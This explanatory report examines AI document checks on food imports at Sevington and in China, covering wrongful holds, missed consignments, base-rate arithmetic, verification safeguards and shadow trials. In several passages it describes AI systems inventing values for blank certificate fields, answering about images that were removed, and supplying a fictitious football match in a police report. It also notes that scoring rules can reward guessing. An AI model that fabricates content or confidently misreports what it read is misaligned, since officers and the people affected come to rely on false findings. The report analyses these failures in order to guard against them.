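# Safeguards Against Wrong Holds, Missed Consignments and Invented Content in AI Document Checks on Imports

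## How import documents are checked and what the AI does

A consignment is a batch of goods under one set of import documents. A lorry of meat, for example, carries a health certificate from the exporting country, an invoice, a packing list and usually some transport documents. An officer first compares these papers with one another and with the import rules, without looking at the goods. This is called the document check. The work is slow and repetitive, and in the last few years some authorities have given part of it to artificial intelligence (AI). China's customs service began introducing one such system nationwide at the end of 2023. In Britain, a borough council in Kent announced another in February 2026, for the site that checks food arriving through Dover and the Channel Tunnel.

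A system of this kind can flag and stop a consignment that complies with the rules. This is a wrongful hold, and it costs the importer money because goods such as chilled meat lose value every day. The system can also clear a consignment that does not comply, which is called a missed consignment and can bring contaminated food or an animal disease into the country. If the system contains a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, compare and write documents, it can also hallucinate. This means it produces plausible output that neither the documents nor the rules support, such as a certificate number that appears nowhere on the certificate.

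### From notification to release

Great Britain's import checks follow the Official Controls Regulation, a 2017 EU law that the country kept in amended form after Brexit. Suppose a British wholesaler has bought frozen chicken from Poland. Before the lorry reaches the coast, the wholesaler's customs agent files a notification on IPAFFS, the government's online system for announcing imports of animals, plants and food. The agent fills in a Common Health Entry Document (CHED), which states what the goods are, where they come from and where they will enter the country. The agent submits it with the commercial papers and the health certificate signed by an official veterinarian in Poland.

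The notification goes to a border control post, the approved site where officials check imports of food, animals and plants. Ashford Port Health says the correct post for products of animal origin arriving at Dover or through the Channel Tunnel is Sevington, beside the M20 motorway. Two public bodies work there. Ashford Port Health Authority, which the borough council runs, checks food, and the Animal and Plant Health Agency, a national body, has duties for animal and plant disease. Both names shorten to APHA, and the council has used the abbreviation for one body in one announcement and for the other in the next, so readers of British border documents need to check which body is meant.

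A port health officer carries out the document check. For frozen poultry from Poland, for example, the officer checks whether the certificate is the right model, the signature and stamp look genuine, the slaughterhouse is approved to export, and the weights, dates and product names agree across the papers. If something is missing or contradictory, the officer queries it with the agent and the consignment waits.

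The next stage is the identity check, in which staff compare the seal number and the labels and marks on the boxes with the load's papers. The physical check is an examination of the goods themselves, and may mean opening boxes, taking the temperature of the meat or sending samples to a laboratory. Only some consignments go through these two stages. IPAFFS selects them according to risk, and officers can call in others when the papers give them reason.

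For meat, an official veterinarian at the post makes the final decision and records it on the CHED. The veterinarian can release the load, hold it until a missing certificate or a laboratory result arrives, or refuse it. A refused load is normally sent back or destroyed. The trade magazine New Food reports that at Sevington the importer also pays for this.

The AI works at the document check, early in this chain. If the software finds nothing wrong with the chicken's papers, and no officer reads them again, and IPAFFS has not picked the load for inspection, the lorry drives on without a person having examined the papers or the meat.

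### From scanned page to verdict

The Food Standards Agency (FSA), the food safety regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, takes advice from a panel of independent experts called the Science Council. A briefing paper in the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025) lists the components that developers are likely to combine in a document checker for ports. The list describes a general type of system rather than a product in use, but it is detailed enough to show how the Polish chicken would be checked.

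Optical character recognition (OCR) software first converts the image of each page into text. It reads clean print reliably but makes many more errors on handwriting, low-resolution scans and text with stamps across it. A classification model then labels each page by type, such as health certificate, invoice or packing list. The label determines which details the software looks for next, so if the model labels a packing list as an invoice, the software will look for a price that is not there.

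The third step is extraction, in which the software picks out the relevant fields: certificate number, product, approval number of the slaughterhouse, net weight and dates. Simple programs find a field by its position on a known form, while an LLM can find it in an unfamiliar layout or another language. However, the LLM may supply a value where the page has none.

The software then compares the fields across documents. It might find, for example, a net weight of 18,040 kg on the certificate and 18,400 kg on the invoice (illustrative figures). It also checks the fields against the rules, such as whether a product from a particular country needs a given certificate. For that step the briefing proposes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program first fetches the relevant regulation or guidance and the LLM then answers from that text. The briefing's description of the port system says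 retrieval confines the output to what the sources support, but its glossary says only that retrieval lowers the risk of error or hallucination. The glossary's claim is safer to rely on, since a model can misread a rule it has been given, and the program can fetch the wrong rule or an old one.

An anomaly detector then looks for unusual patterns across loads, such as a certificate number that has appeared before or a sudden rise in a product from a region that never used to send it. Finally, the system gives a verdict. This may be just a pass or fail, or it may include a reason and a confidence score, which is the system's numerical estimate of how likely a reading or verdict is to be right.

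A mistake made early in this process carries through to every later step. The mismatch between 18,040 and 18,400 could come from a clerk in Poland who swapped two digits, from OCR software that misread one of the pages, or from a trader who loaded meat that the certificate does not cover. The flag looks the same in all three cases. An officer can usually rule out a misreading in seconds if both pages are shown side by side, but not if the screen shows only the words "weight discrepancy".

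### The system at Sevington

Ashford Port Health's *Ashford Borough Council Leads the UK with AI Innovation in Border Controls* (2026), dated 27 February, is the first public account of the British system. The council built the system with Salesforce, the business software company, and Cospire Technologies. "Intelligent Document Processing" captures the import papers and structures their contents, and AI then makes the initial compliance checks that officers used to make by hand. The council does not state whether any of this uses an LLM.

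Food Manufacture's *AI compliance checks launched at Sevington Border Control Post* describes a system that developers designed to mimic officers' work. Project staff spent an extended period at Sevington recording how officers check papers, and Ashford Borough Council (2026) says the resulting system replicates the manual process accurately, but faster and more consistently. Copying officers is useful because they know things about real certificates that no rulebook contains. However, the software may also inherit whatever officers habitually overlook, and even perfect agreement with them would not prove its verdicts right.

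The latest figures come from Ashford Port Health's *Smart Borders are Strong Borders* (2026), published in July. The service handles around 30,000 import notifications a month. It credits the AI, together with redesigned workflows and other custom software, with a productivity gain of around 40%, and it cut its charge for a consignment of up to six tonnes from £68 to £63. The 40% figure is hard to use because the service does not define productivity and gives no way to separate the AI's share from that of the new workflows. The gain also doesn't show that the checks are better, since clearing every consignment without reading its documents would raise productivity too.

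The council's two launch announcements and its July statement do not include the information most needed to judge the system, such as the rate of wrongful holds, the rate of missed consignments or the results of any trial comparing the AI with officers. They also do not describe a review procedure. The council calls the initial stage "fully automated" and also insists that the technology supports officers rather than replacing them. Both can be true, but they do not make clear whether an officer looks at every file the AI has passed, some of them, or only the files it has flagged.

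The council's general governance does not fill the gap. In its annual governance statement, signed on 23 June 2026, Ashford Borough Council mentions requirements for human oversight and regular monitoring of AI, but does not say how they apply to import documents. Its AI policy was still going through formal approval at that point, about four months after the Sevington system was announced. The statement also lists the nine internal audits completed during the year, which covered subjects such as cemeteries, business rates and the waste contract, but not port health.

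The council also has a reason to present the system favourably. The UK government is negotiating an agreement with the EU that could end most checks on food from the continent and much of the work at Sevington. In April 2026 the council's director for port health, Anthony Baldock, wrote to a parliamentary committee to oppose this change. He argued, among other things, that it would waste the gains from AI-enabled automation, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Ashford Borough Council Corporate Director for Port Health* (2026). The council's claims may still be true, but nobody without a stake in the matter has yet published a measurement that would confirm them.

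### China and elsewhere

*Smart Document Review* (Zhao, 2025), a set of slides from China Customs' general operations department, describes a system for checking the inspection and quarantine certificates that foreign governments issue. Officers previously had to check a veterinary certificate's format, signature handwriting, official seal and contents one by one, moving between several websites and databases. The new system reads the certificate, fetches the official template and the signing officer's details, and shows the comparison on one screen with warnings of any mismatches. It covered 30 types of certificate from 19 countries or regions in October 2023 and nearly 100 types in 2024, when it reviewed 286,000 certificates. An automatic comparison takes 109 seconds on average, which Zhao says is ten times as efficient as manual work.

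In this design, customs officers "review and confirm" what the system shows them. They can do this with a single click, which also makes it easy to accept a wrong result.

The only quality figure in the slides is a "recognition success rate" of over 95%. It measures how well the system reads documents, so it does not show how often the system stops a good consignment or passes a bad one. It is also ambiguous, because Zhao does not say what it is a percentage of. Suppose, for illustration, that a certificate has 20 fields and that mistakes are independent. If 95% is the share of whole certificates read without a mistake, 5 in 100 certificates contain an error. If it is the share of single fields read correctly, the chance of an error-free certificate is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

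GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, reports such a figure more clearly by counting whole documents. In a test on personal documents, none of them import papers, its engineers' software succeeded on 76 of 78 passports and 17 of 18 practising certificates, but only 13 of 16 nursing transcripts. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a single average across document types can hide a type that the software reads badly. This matters for border control because staff at a border control post handle many types.

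Other authorities use AI at the border to choose what to inspect rather than to check documents. The US Food and Drug Administration has long ranked import entries by risk with a program called PREDICT, which scores data about each shipment. *Artificial intelligence for food safety*, from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), reviews examples from five countries, including setting priorities for import sampling and using language models to process regulatory data. Good results from ranking programs are weak evidence for document checkers, because a ranking error sends inspectors to the wrong lorry, while a document-checking error can remove the only examination a consignment was going to get.

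### What the Science Council's workshop contributes

Few measurements have been published, so much of the British discussion of safeguards relies on the workshop for which the Science Council wrote its briefing. The FSA brought together people from regulation, food production and supply, food safety and AI, and gave them four case studies: safety assessment of manufactured foods, certification audits, meat inspection in abattoirs, and document inspection at ports. The port case study described a system that the FSA and software developers were exploring, and included the question of what safeguards would manage false positives, false negatives, omissions and hallucinations.

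The FSA Science Council records that participants wanted a button for users to challenge a result, and a log of how often people press it and who they are. They wanted humans to keep sampling "even when it looks like it's working". They also asked for known confidence levels and for reasons that an officer can inspect. They suggested spot audits and shadow testing, in which the system runs alongside officers and its results are compared with theirs, but only the officers' decisions count. They wanted the system introduced gradually, with clear roles for people and machines, and updated by the people who maintain it whenever the rules change.

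They declined to give a figure for how accurate is accurate enough. They agreed that no fixed threshold would justify removing human oversight everywhere, and that the fair comparison is with the accuracy of present inspection. That is sensible, but the comparison requires someone to have measured the officers' accuracy, and Ashford's public statements contain no such figure either.

The FSA Science Council goes further than the port group. It concludes that AI must not replace human judgement in regulatory inspections, and that system logs should record AI output separately from human decisions. It also notes that many AI tools in food safety are still prototypes or pilots, and may not perform in daily operation as they did in trials.

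All of this is expert opinion. Nobody at the workshop ran a document checker, tested it on certificates with known faults or counted what a challenge button catches. The workshop record is also less exact than its quotation marks suggest, because the remark about logging the challenge button appears word for word under both the certification case and the port case, and it is unclear which discussion produced it. The safeguards are reasonable to build and test, and several have a track record in other fields, but the participants' agreement is not evidence that they work on import documents.

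### How many flags are right

Judging any of these systems requires three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of non-compliant consignments that the check flags, and specificity is the share of compliant consignments that it clears. Both describe the checker. The third quantity, which people tend to forget, is the base rate, which describes the traffic and is the share of all consignments that are non-compliant.

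In an illustrative example, a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% checks 10,000 consignments, 1% of which are non-compliant. Every flag stops a consignment. The system catches 90 of the 100 non-compliant consignments and misses 10. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 compliant ones and wrongly holds 495. Officers therefore face 585 flags, of which about 85% are wrong, despite the system's high sensitivity and specificity.

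The cause is the size of the two groups. Five per cent of a very large number of lawful consignments is far more than 90% of a small number of unlawful ones. If b is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

b × sensitivity ÷ [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

and it moves a long way when only b changes. All the figures below are illustrative, with the same system and 10,000 consignments each time.

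| Base rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongful holds | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

A supplier who tests a system on a file in which half the certificates are faulty will report flags that are nearly always right, but the buyer will not see that performance at the port. Where wrongful holds are the problem, the priority is to improve specificity. At a base rate of 1%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases the share of flags that are right only from 15% to about 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% increases it to about 48%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here because a system that cleared everything would score 99%, while the system in the example scores just under 95%.

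The Science Council's briefing gives formulas for recall (also called sensitivity) and precision, the share of flags that are right. It also calls precision "accuracy", which can confuse readers because accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right. A checker that clears every consignment can score high on that measure when few consignments have problems. Because precision depends on the base rate, a figure from one port or product does not apply to another.

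At three times the volume, roughly the monthly flow of notifications at Sevington, the illustrative system would produce 1,485 wrongful holds and 30 missed consignments a month. These figures show how much trouble a respectable-looking specificity would cause for importers and for the officers who have to clear the queue. They are not estimates for Ashford, whose real rates are unpublished.

The true base rate is hard to establish. Ashford reports more than 226,000 kg of unsafe food stopped since November 2024, but that figure is a weight rather than a share of consignments, and it covers only what officers found. Baldock told the customs broker EORI UK, in its *If You Don't Look, You Don't Find*, that his staff see a fair amount of fraud, and added, "I don't think we're looking enough for it." He has an interest in saying so because he is campaigning to keep the checks, but the logic holds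 regardless, since an authority that examines only what its system flags will learn how many flags were wrong and very little about what it missed.

### When the papers are in order and the goods are not

A document check compares papers with each other and with the rules, so however well an AI reads, it cannot detect a problem that the papers don't show. If a trader hides a pallet of undeclared meat behind a properly certified load, the certificate, the invoice and the packing list will all agree. Baldock describes a similar problem at Sevington, where traders declare products as low risk and hide them in a trailer when they belong in a higher category. Food can also spoil on the road after the veterinarian has signed the certificate. New Food's account of the Ashford seizures includes food that was badly stored, or contaminated before or during transit, as well as food that had the wrong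 documents. A good forgery can also pass the check, and participants in the workshop's certification group warned that AI may accept falsified records as genuine.

Dover Port Health Authority, which searches vehicles at the port, says that AI and automated paperwork checks cannot spot concealed illegal meat but officers on the ground can (FarmingUK, *Over 14 tonnes of illegal meat seized at Dover*). The authority is not neutral, because it was waiting to hear about its funding at the time and objects to inspecting goods inland. But it is right on this point, and the 14.2 tonnes it seized at the end of March 2026 are an example of what paperwork does not reveal. Even a correct flag helps only if the lorry arrives for inspection. FarmingUK's *Illegal meat and plant imports bypass Dover checks in 'drive-by' loophole* reports that 18% of the animal-product consignments directed to Sevington for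 inspection in November 2025 never arrived.

The 90% sensitivity in the illustrative stream assumed that every non-compliant consignment leaves some trace in its papers. If 40 of the 100 have faultless documents, the system can catch at most 60, and at a 90% detection rate it finds 54. The system's supplier could still report a sensitivity of 90%, measured on faulty paperwork, while 46 of the 100 non-compliant consignments went through.

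## How misreadings and invented content arise, and how to catch them

When the papers do reveal a problem, the system still has to read them correctly, and the health certificate for the Polish chicken gives it at least six chances to go wrong. A misread digit usually makes two documents disagree, so it tends to stop a lawful load. When a language model makes up a value, it produces whatever normally appears in that place, so the documents usually agree and an unlawful load tends to get through. Wrongful holds appear in the officers' queue every day and importers complain about them, but an invented value that completes a defective certificate attracts no attention.

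### One certificate, six errors

In this illustrative example, the slaughterhouse's approval number on a certificate ends in 301, but a fold in the paper runs through the 3 and the OCR software reads 801. No approved plant has that number, so the system flags the load and it is wrongly held. A misreading could also turn an unapproved plant's number into an approved one and cause a missed consignment, but a random error rarely produces a number that is valid and also matches the other papers.

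At the extraction step, the software looks for the trailer door seal number on the certificate. The veterinarian left that field empty, so an officer should query the certificate. However, the haulier's transport document gives a seal number, and an LLM with both documents in its input may copy that number into the data extracted from the certificate. The next step would then compare the number with itself and find a match, and the load would go through as a missed consignment.

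The software may also fail to read stamps on the certificate as text. If it misses the official stamp in the corner, it reports the certificate as unstamped and causes a wrongful hold. If it misses the word "cancelled" because it is stamped diagonally across a table, it clears a certificate that the Polish authority has withdrawn.

Errors in matching product descriptions can also cause either a wrong hold or a missed consignment. If the invoice lists "filet z piersi kurczaka" and the certificate lists "chicken breast fillet", a program that fails to recognise them as the same product holds the load for no reason. Matching too loosely is more dangerous. Seasoned raw meat counts as a meat preparation and needs a different model of certificate from plain meat, but an LLM may treat seasoned chicken strips on the invoice and plain chicken on the certificate as the same frozen chicken and pass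 the load. The Food Standards Agency Science Council's *Appendix A*, the briefing for the 2025 workshop, lists misinterpretation of subtle language among the unresolved risks.

Then the system applies the import rules, which an LLM may misstate. Transport Journal (2026) relays an example from the Customs Support Group, a customs services company. Staff at the International Meat Trade Association asked an AI model whether they could legally export chicken feet from the UK to China, and it wrongly answered yes. The story is second-hand, and the company has an interest in recommending human customs experts, but an LLM could plausibly make the same kind of mistake at an import post. A wrong "yes" there would result in a missed consignment, and an invented requirement, such as a laboratory report that no rule requires, would result in a wrongful hold.

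Finally, the certificate may be a forgery. Software that reads a forged page perfectly will still clear it if every field is present and agrees with the others. The Food Standards Agency Science Council's *Appendix C* includes a workshop response noting that the same pen used across shifts could be a warning sign in a handwritten log. Text extraction loses that clue because it keeps only the words. The workshop briefing describes LLMs as promising for spotting suspicious edits, but it cites no test of this.

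Forgers can use AI too. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reports that a US appeals board found a contractor may have done so. A forger using AI could produce a set of papers whose fields all agree, and a document checker mostly tests for agreement.

### Why a language model fills a gap

An LLM writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, given everything before it. In the completed forms it learned from, a number nearly always followed the words "seal number". When that box is empty, the most likely continuation is still a number in the usual format, and nothing in the procedure checks whether that number is on the page. Bee Newboult of the Customs Support Group explains it similarly in Transport Journal, saying that the models predict probabilities and fill gaps with something plausible where their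 training data are ambiguous.

Developers can make this worse by using an output template that doesn't allow the model to leave a field empty. Testing can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct value and nothing for either a wrong value or an admission that the value is unreadable. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so developers who tune a system to do well on that test will end up with one that guesses.

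A penalty for wrong values changes the sum. If each one costs c points, a guess that has probability p of being right earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty, every guess pays. With c = 9, a guess pays only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. An authority that buys a document checker can write its own acceptance test, so it can choose c, and it should choose a high value for fields where a wrong entry could clear an unlawful load.

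The workshop responses note that current AI systems are designed to produce an answer. Hetzscholdt, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, adds that developers have a commercial reason for this, because users notice and criticise a refusal, whereas a made-up answer looks like success. This is one commentator's reading of developers' motives, from a personal blog, but it fits the scoring argument.

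Retrieval-augmented generation reduces invented content by putting the text of the relevant rule in the model's input. If the input includes the paragraph on chicken feet, the most likely continuation is a restatement of that paragraph. Without it, the model generates an answer from a mix of what it learned about poultry exports in training.

Retrieval can still fail in several ways. These programs usually cut long regulations into short passages and fetch the few that most resemble the question, so they may fetch the general permission for poultry meat but miss an exception three pages later. The fetched passage may also not cover the point, which again leaves the model without the information it needs. Retrieval does not help with the empty seal field, because no regulation contains the seal number of a particular lorry.

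### What the measurements cover

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that uses an LLM to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department tried it in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 others. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

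The 9% figure does not separate invented content from omissions, and summarising a long interview is a different task from copying a weight off a certificate. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many import files would contain an error. In the pilot, the department checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool, but the decision-makers had seen only summaries that specialists had already approved. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether a caseworker would notice a bad summary. Even with that screening, 23% of the 26 users who answered the survey, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

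A port cannot copy the filter, because someone who reads every certificate in full to check the AI has already done the document check. Saying that a human decides does not help much either. When a member of parliament asked in April 2026 how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), stressed in *Asylum* that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. That rule limits the software's authority, but an officer who works from a wrong summary can still reach a wrong decision.

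A more extreme test removes the source. According to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI questioned its o3 model about images that testers had removed, and the model gave an answer in 86.7% of cases. The model dates from 2025, and he notes that training to admit "I can't" is still uneven between versions, so the figure should not be applied to a current product. Port staff can easily run a similar test by deleting the second page of a certificate, blanking out the seal number or uploading an empty file, then counting how often the system still reports a value.

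The public statements from Ashford and the slides from China Customs give no error rate for faded, stamped or handwritten import papers, so an authority has to measure its own. Two people separately transcribe a set of real certificates and settle their differences to produce a reference answer for every field. The set should include clean prints, poor scans, handwriting and text under stamps, with a separate result for each. It also needs plenty of blank fields. Staff then sort the system's answers into four groups: correct values, wrong values, values supplied for blank fields, and values the system missed.

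People can easily conclude too much from a small sample. If a system invents nothing in 200 blank fields, its true rate of invention could still be as high as about 1.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after a run without failures is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

### Invented content in official work

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher, saying that her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. The refusal letter listed duties she had never done or described, including wiring control circuits and building robot panels. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a lawyer's newspaper column that relays the Toronto Star's reporting, adds that the letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified the content. Adé's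 lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file.

New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the department's stated position that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. It also repeats the Star's account that an AI-assisted review fabricated the duties. A mix-up with another applicant's file would look the same from outside, and in either case the officer's verification failed. The import equivalent is a wrongful hold. The error came to light because the applicant could read the stated reason and recognise it as false. When a system wrongly clears a load, nobody is in a position to spot the error this way.

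A false item in a West Midlands Police report took much longer to trace. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on public events, was considering whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The report for the group cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026) records that one interviewee traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination.

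The force's chief constable had told MPs in December that the item came from social media scraping and in January that it came from a Google search, then wrote to correct himself. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he had not known, and refers to evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

The group decided to exclude the away supporters on 16 October, before the report containing the invented match went to its meeting on 24 October, so the match did not cause the ban, although some accounts suggest it did. The later meeting was supposed to consider the question afresh. However, the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Beyond the problem with Copilot, Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police assessment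 and that the force had not properly validated all its material.

Another error in the report resembles one that document checkers make. The police wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable called the number a professional assumption, so its origin is uncertain. If it came from the remark about Paris, the police attached a real figure to the wrong event, and someone who searched the notes for "5,000" would have found it and wrongly concluded that the claim was correct.

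Invented references have also passed through ordinary drafting and review. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after a civil rights group identified at least six of its 67 sources as inventions. Researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These counts come from documents that had already aroused suspicion, so they are not general error rates. Like an invented certificate number, an invented reference has the right format, and only a lookup reveals that it does not exist.

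### Tying each value to the page

The controls work in sequence on each value the system extracts. When a value fails one of them, the system should pass it to an officer with the page image, because a failure at this stage is more often a reading problem than evidence against the importer.

OCR software can record the position of every word it reads, as a page number and a rectangle on that page. The system stores the position with the value, and the officer's screen shows the two side by side. For the empty seal field, the program will find either no rectangle or one on the transport document, and either result exposes the copied number. The Home Office left source references out of its summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said that they saved little time as a result. Participants in the certification group suggested linking every judgement to its data source and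 identifying any assumption the model had made, according to the Food Standards Agency Science Council's record.

The program must take each value's position on the page from the OCR output, because an LLM asked for the position can invent a page reference as readily as it invents a value. Even a correct position can belong to the wrong number. When a certificate prints gross and net weight next to each other, for example, the program may draw a rectangle around the gross weight when the check needs the net weight. The image on the screen should therefore include the field's printed label, so that the reviewer can see which weight was read.

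Next, ordinary code compares the extracted value with the text at that position, character by character. It also compares any rule the LLM quotes with the authority's stored copy of the regulation. If the wording differs, the LLM has changed it or made it up, and the program rejects the answer. This check is one of the strongest defences against invented content, and it takes almost no computing power.

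Matching extracted values against the OCR text has three weaknesses. First, if the OCR software has read 801 for 301, the match succeeds because both sides contain the same mistake. Second, the code has to ignore harmless differences such as line breaks, and each allowance can let a real error through. Third, a program that mishandles punctuation can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because 18.040 kg means a little over eighteen tonnes on many continental invoices, while a British reader would take it for about eighteen kilograms.

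The third weakness is that an LLM can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct quotation. It may quote, word for word, the paragraph that admits plain poultry meat from approved plants and wrongly conclude that the seasoned strips may enter. Exact matching confirms that the quotation is accurate but does not check the conclusion. Where the same question comes up every day, a specialist can settle it once and put the answer in a fixed table of products, countries and certificate models, so that the LLM is not used for that step. For rarer products, an officer has to read the rule.

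The output template should also let the system return no value, preferably with separate answers for "blank on the page" and "cannot read". If the field is blank, the agent needs a corrected certificate from Poland; if it is unreadable, a better scan may be enough. An LLM may still fill the field anyway, so the test with deliberately blanked certificates is worth repeating after every software update. A system can also be too cautious and answer "cannot read" at every faint digit. Officers then spend their day on compliant certificates, and sooner or later someone will loosen the setting.

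### Second readings and fixed arithmetic

Only a fresh reading of the page will catch the 801. The second reader should work from the image without seeing the first result. It should preferably be a different kind of software, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

How much this achieves depends on whether the readers' errors are related. If, for example, each reader gets 2% of fields wrong and their errors are unrelated, the probability that both get the same field wrong is 0.02 × 0.02. That is 4 fields in 10,000, compared with 200 for a single reader. But a defect in the paper itself, such as the fold through the 3, may well mislead both. If half of each reader's errors come from such defects and produce the same wrong value, the readers will agree on a wrong value in about 100 fields in 10,000. The second reading then catches only half of the first reader's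 mistakes, even though the screen shows agreement on nearly every field.

Disagreements between the two readers also create work. If a certificate has 20 fields and the readers' errors are unrelated, they will differ on at least one field in about 55% of certificates (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If the authority limits the second reading to the four fields where an error could do the most harm, the share falls to about 15%. An officer can be the second reader for those fields, as long as the screen hides the software's value until the officer has typed in their own.

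Fixed code should handle dates, weights and totals. An LLM can produce a total as likely text, just as it produces a seal number, and may be right most of the time without adding anything up. A few lines of code can add the weights on the packing list, compare the sum with the certificate, and check that slaughter came before freezing and the signature before the lorry's arrival. Code can also check some identifiers, such as shipping container numbers, which end in a check digit. Recalculating that digit from the other characters catches most single misread characters.

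Fixed code tests only the values it receives, though. If the freezing date is blank and the LLM fills it in, it will most likely supply a date between the slaughter and signature dates in its input, and that date will pass every test. The page pointer and the exact match therefore have to come before the arithmetic. Code can also enforce a rule too strictly. A program that requires identical weights on every paper will hold loads because one clerk rounded to the nearest kilogram and another did not.

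### Confirming the certificate with the issuing authority

None of these steps establishes that the certificate is genuine. To confirm that, the border authority has to ask the authority that issued it. The program sends the certificate number to the issuing country's register and compares the returned record with the paper. It checks every field because a forger can use the number of a real certificate and change the product or the weight.

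The program should use a register address that the foreign authority supplied in advance. A web link or QR code on the certificate is unsafe, since a forger can print one that leads to an imitation of the register. The border authority should also keep a list of the certificate numbers it has already accepted, so that it can flag a second load travelling on the same certificate. China's system for veterinary certificates makes part of this check by fetching the official template and the signing officer's details. A forger who has seen a real certificate can copy both, but would find it harder to fake a matching record in the register.

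Confirming a certificate depends on the exporting country having a register and opening it to foreign officials. If a veterinarian signs the certificate in the evening and a clerk enters it in the register the next morning, a program that checks in between will find no record, and a lawful load will be delayed. The register will also contain any mistakes the veterinarian made on the certificate, and a corrupt official can enter a false record as easily as sign a false certificate.

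Even an accurate record describes only the goods the veterinarian certified. A trader can obtain a certificate for 18,040 kg of inspected chicken, sell that chicken elsewhere and fill the trailer with meat from a plant no authority has approved. Every value in the record still matches the page, the other papers and the register in Poland, so the substitution will be discovered only if someone at the border control post opens the trailer.

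## Trial runs against officers before the system decides anything

Even with all of these controls in place, an authority may still not know how many wrongful holds and missed consignments its system produces. Shadow testing is a safe way to find out because only the officers' decisions take effect, so the lorry still leaves on time if the system wrongly flags the Polish chicken.

### Running the trial

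The authority first chooses the trial period. At around 30,000 notifications a month, Sevington would produce thousands of files within days, but a short trial misses seasonal products and rare certificates. The FSA Science Council records that the abattoir group at the 2025 workshop wanted trials of six months or more so that they would include rare diseases. Traffic also changes, so a trial in one quiet month would test the system on easier work. In its first 18 months of full operation, Ashford's service handled more than triple the forecast volumes and several major outbreaks of animal disease in Europe, according to Ashford Borough Council's *Ashford Port Health service plays its part in national border safety* (2026).

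Before the trial starts, the authority also lists the products, countries, languages and document types the trial will cover. Otherwise the supplier can leave out files that the software "could not process", which are likely to be the hardest ones. The results should list those files separately, as consignments that still needed an officer.

The software version has to stay fixed during the trial, because if the supplier updates it halfway through, the results will mix two systems. The system must also read the papers as they first arrived. Suppose an officer queries a certificate with no seal number and the agent uploads a corrected one. If the system reads only the corrected certificate, it will clear it, and the trial will record a miss even though the system made no mistake.

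The officer must record their own verdict before seeing the system's, since agreement would otherwise partly reflect officers following the system. For each consignment, the authority records both verdicts and the reasons for them. Without the reasons, it would count as a success a case where the officer stops a consignment of chicken because the seal number is missing and the system stops it because it misread the approval number.

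A senior officer then reads every file on which the software and the officer disagree, plus a random selection of those on which they agree, without knowing which verdict came from the software. The senior officer decides who was right and classifies each error by cause: a misreading, an invented value, a bad match between product descriptions, a misapplied rule, a slip by the officer, or a rule that competent people interpret differently. The remedy depends on the cause. Better scans will help with misreadings, for example, but an ambiguous rule needs clearer guidance, whichever verdict the senior officer supports.

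The senior officer's review takes time. In the earlier illustrative example, the system wrongly flagged 495 of 10,000 consignments. If officers cleared nearly all of those, the senior officer would have about 500 disagreements to settle. If the senior officer also reviewed 500 cases where the system and officers agreed, and spent 15 minutes on each file (both figures are also illustrative), the work would take about 250 hours.

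Everyone involved should agree beforehand on what the trial will count. The Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* (2023) describes a tool, never put into live use, for choosing which food businesses to inspect first. It reports as a limitation that stakeholders evaluated the accuracy of the predictions in different ways. At a port, a supplier might count correctly read fields while officers count correct verdicts, so one could honestly report success and the other failure from the same trial. The main results should be wrongful holds and missed consignments, counted per consignment.

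### When the officers are wrong too

The trial uses officers as the standard, but officers overlook things and disagree with one another. Participants in the workshop's certification group said two auditors can look at the same factory and reach different conclusions. They wanted AI compared with several auditors rather than one.

An authority can measure how often officers agree by giving the same files to two officers who do not confer. Suppose each flags 20 of 1,000 consignments, 10 of them the same. They agree on 980 consignments, or 98%, mainly because both clear nearly everything. When one officer flags a consignment, the other flags it only half the time.

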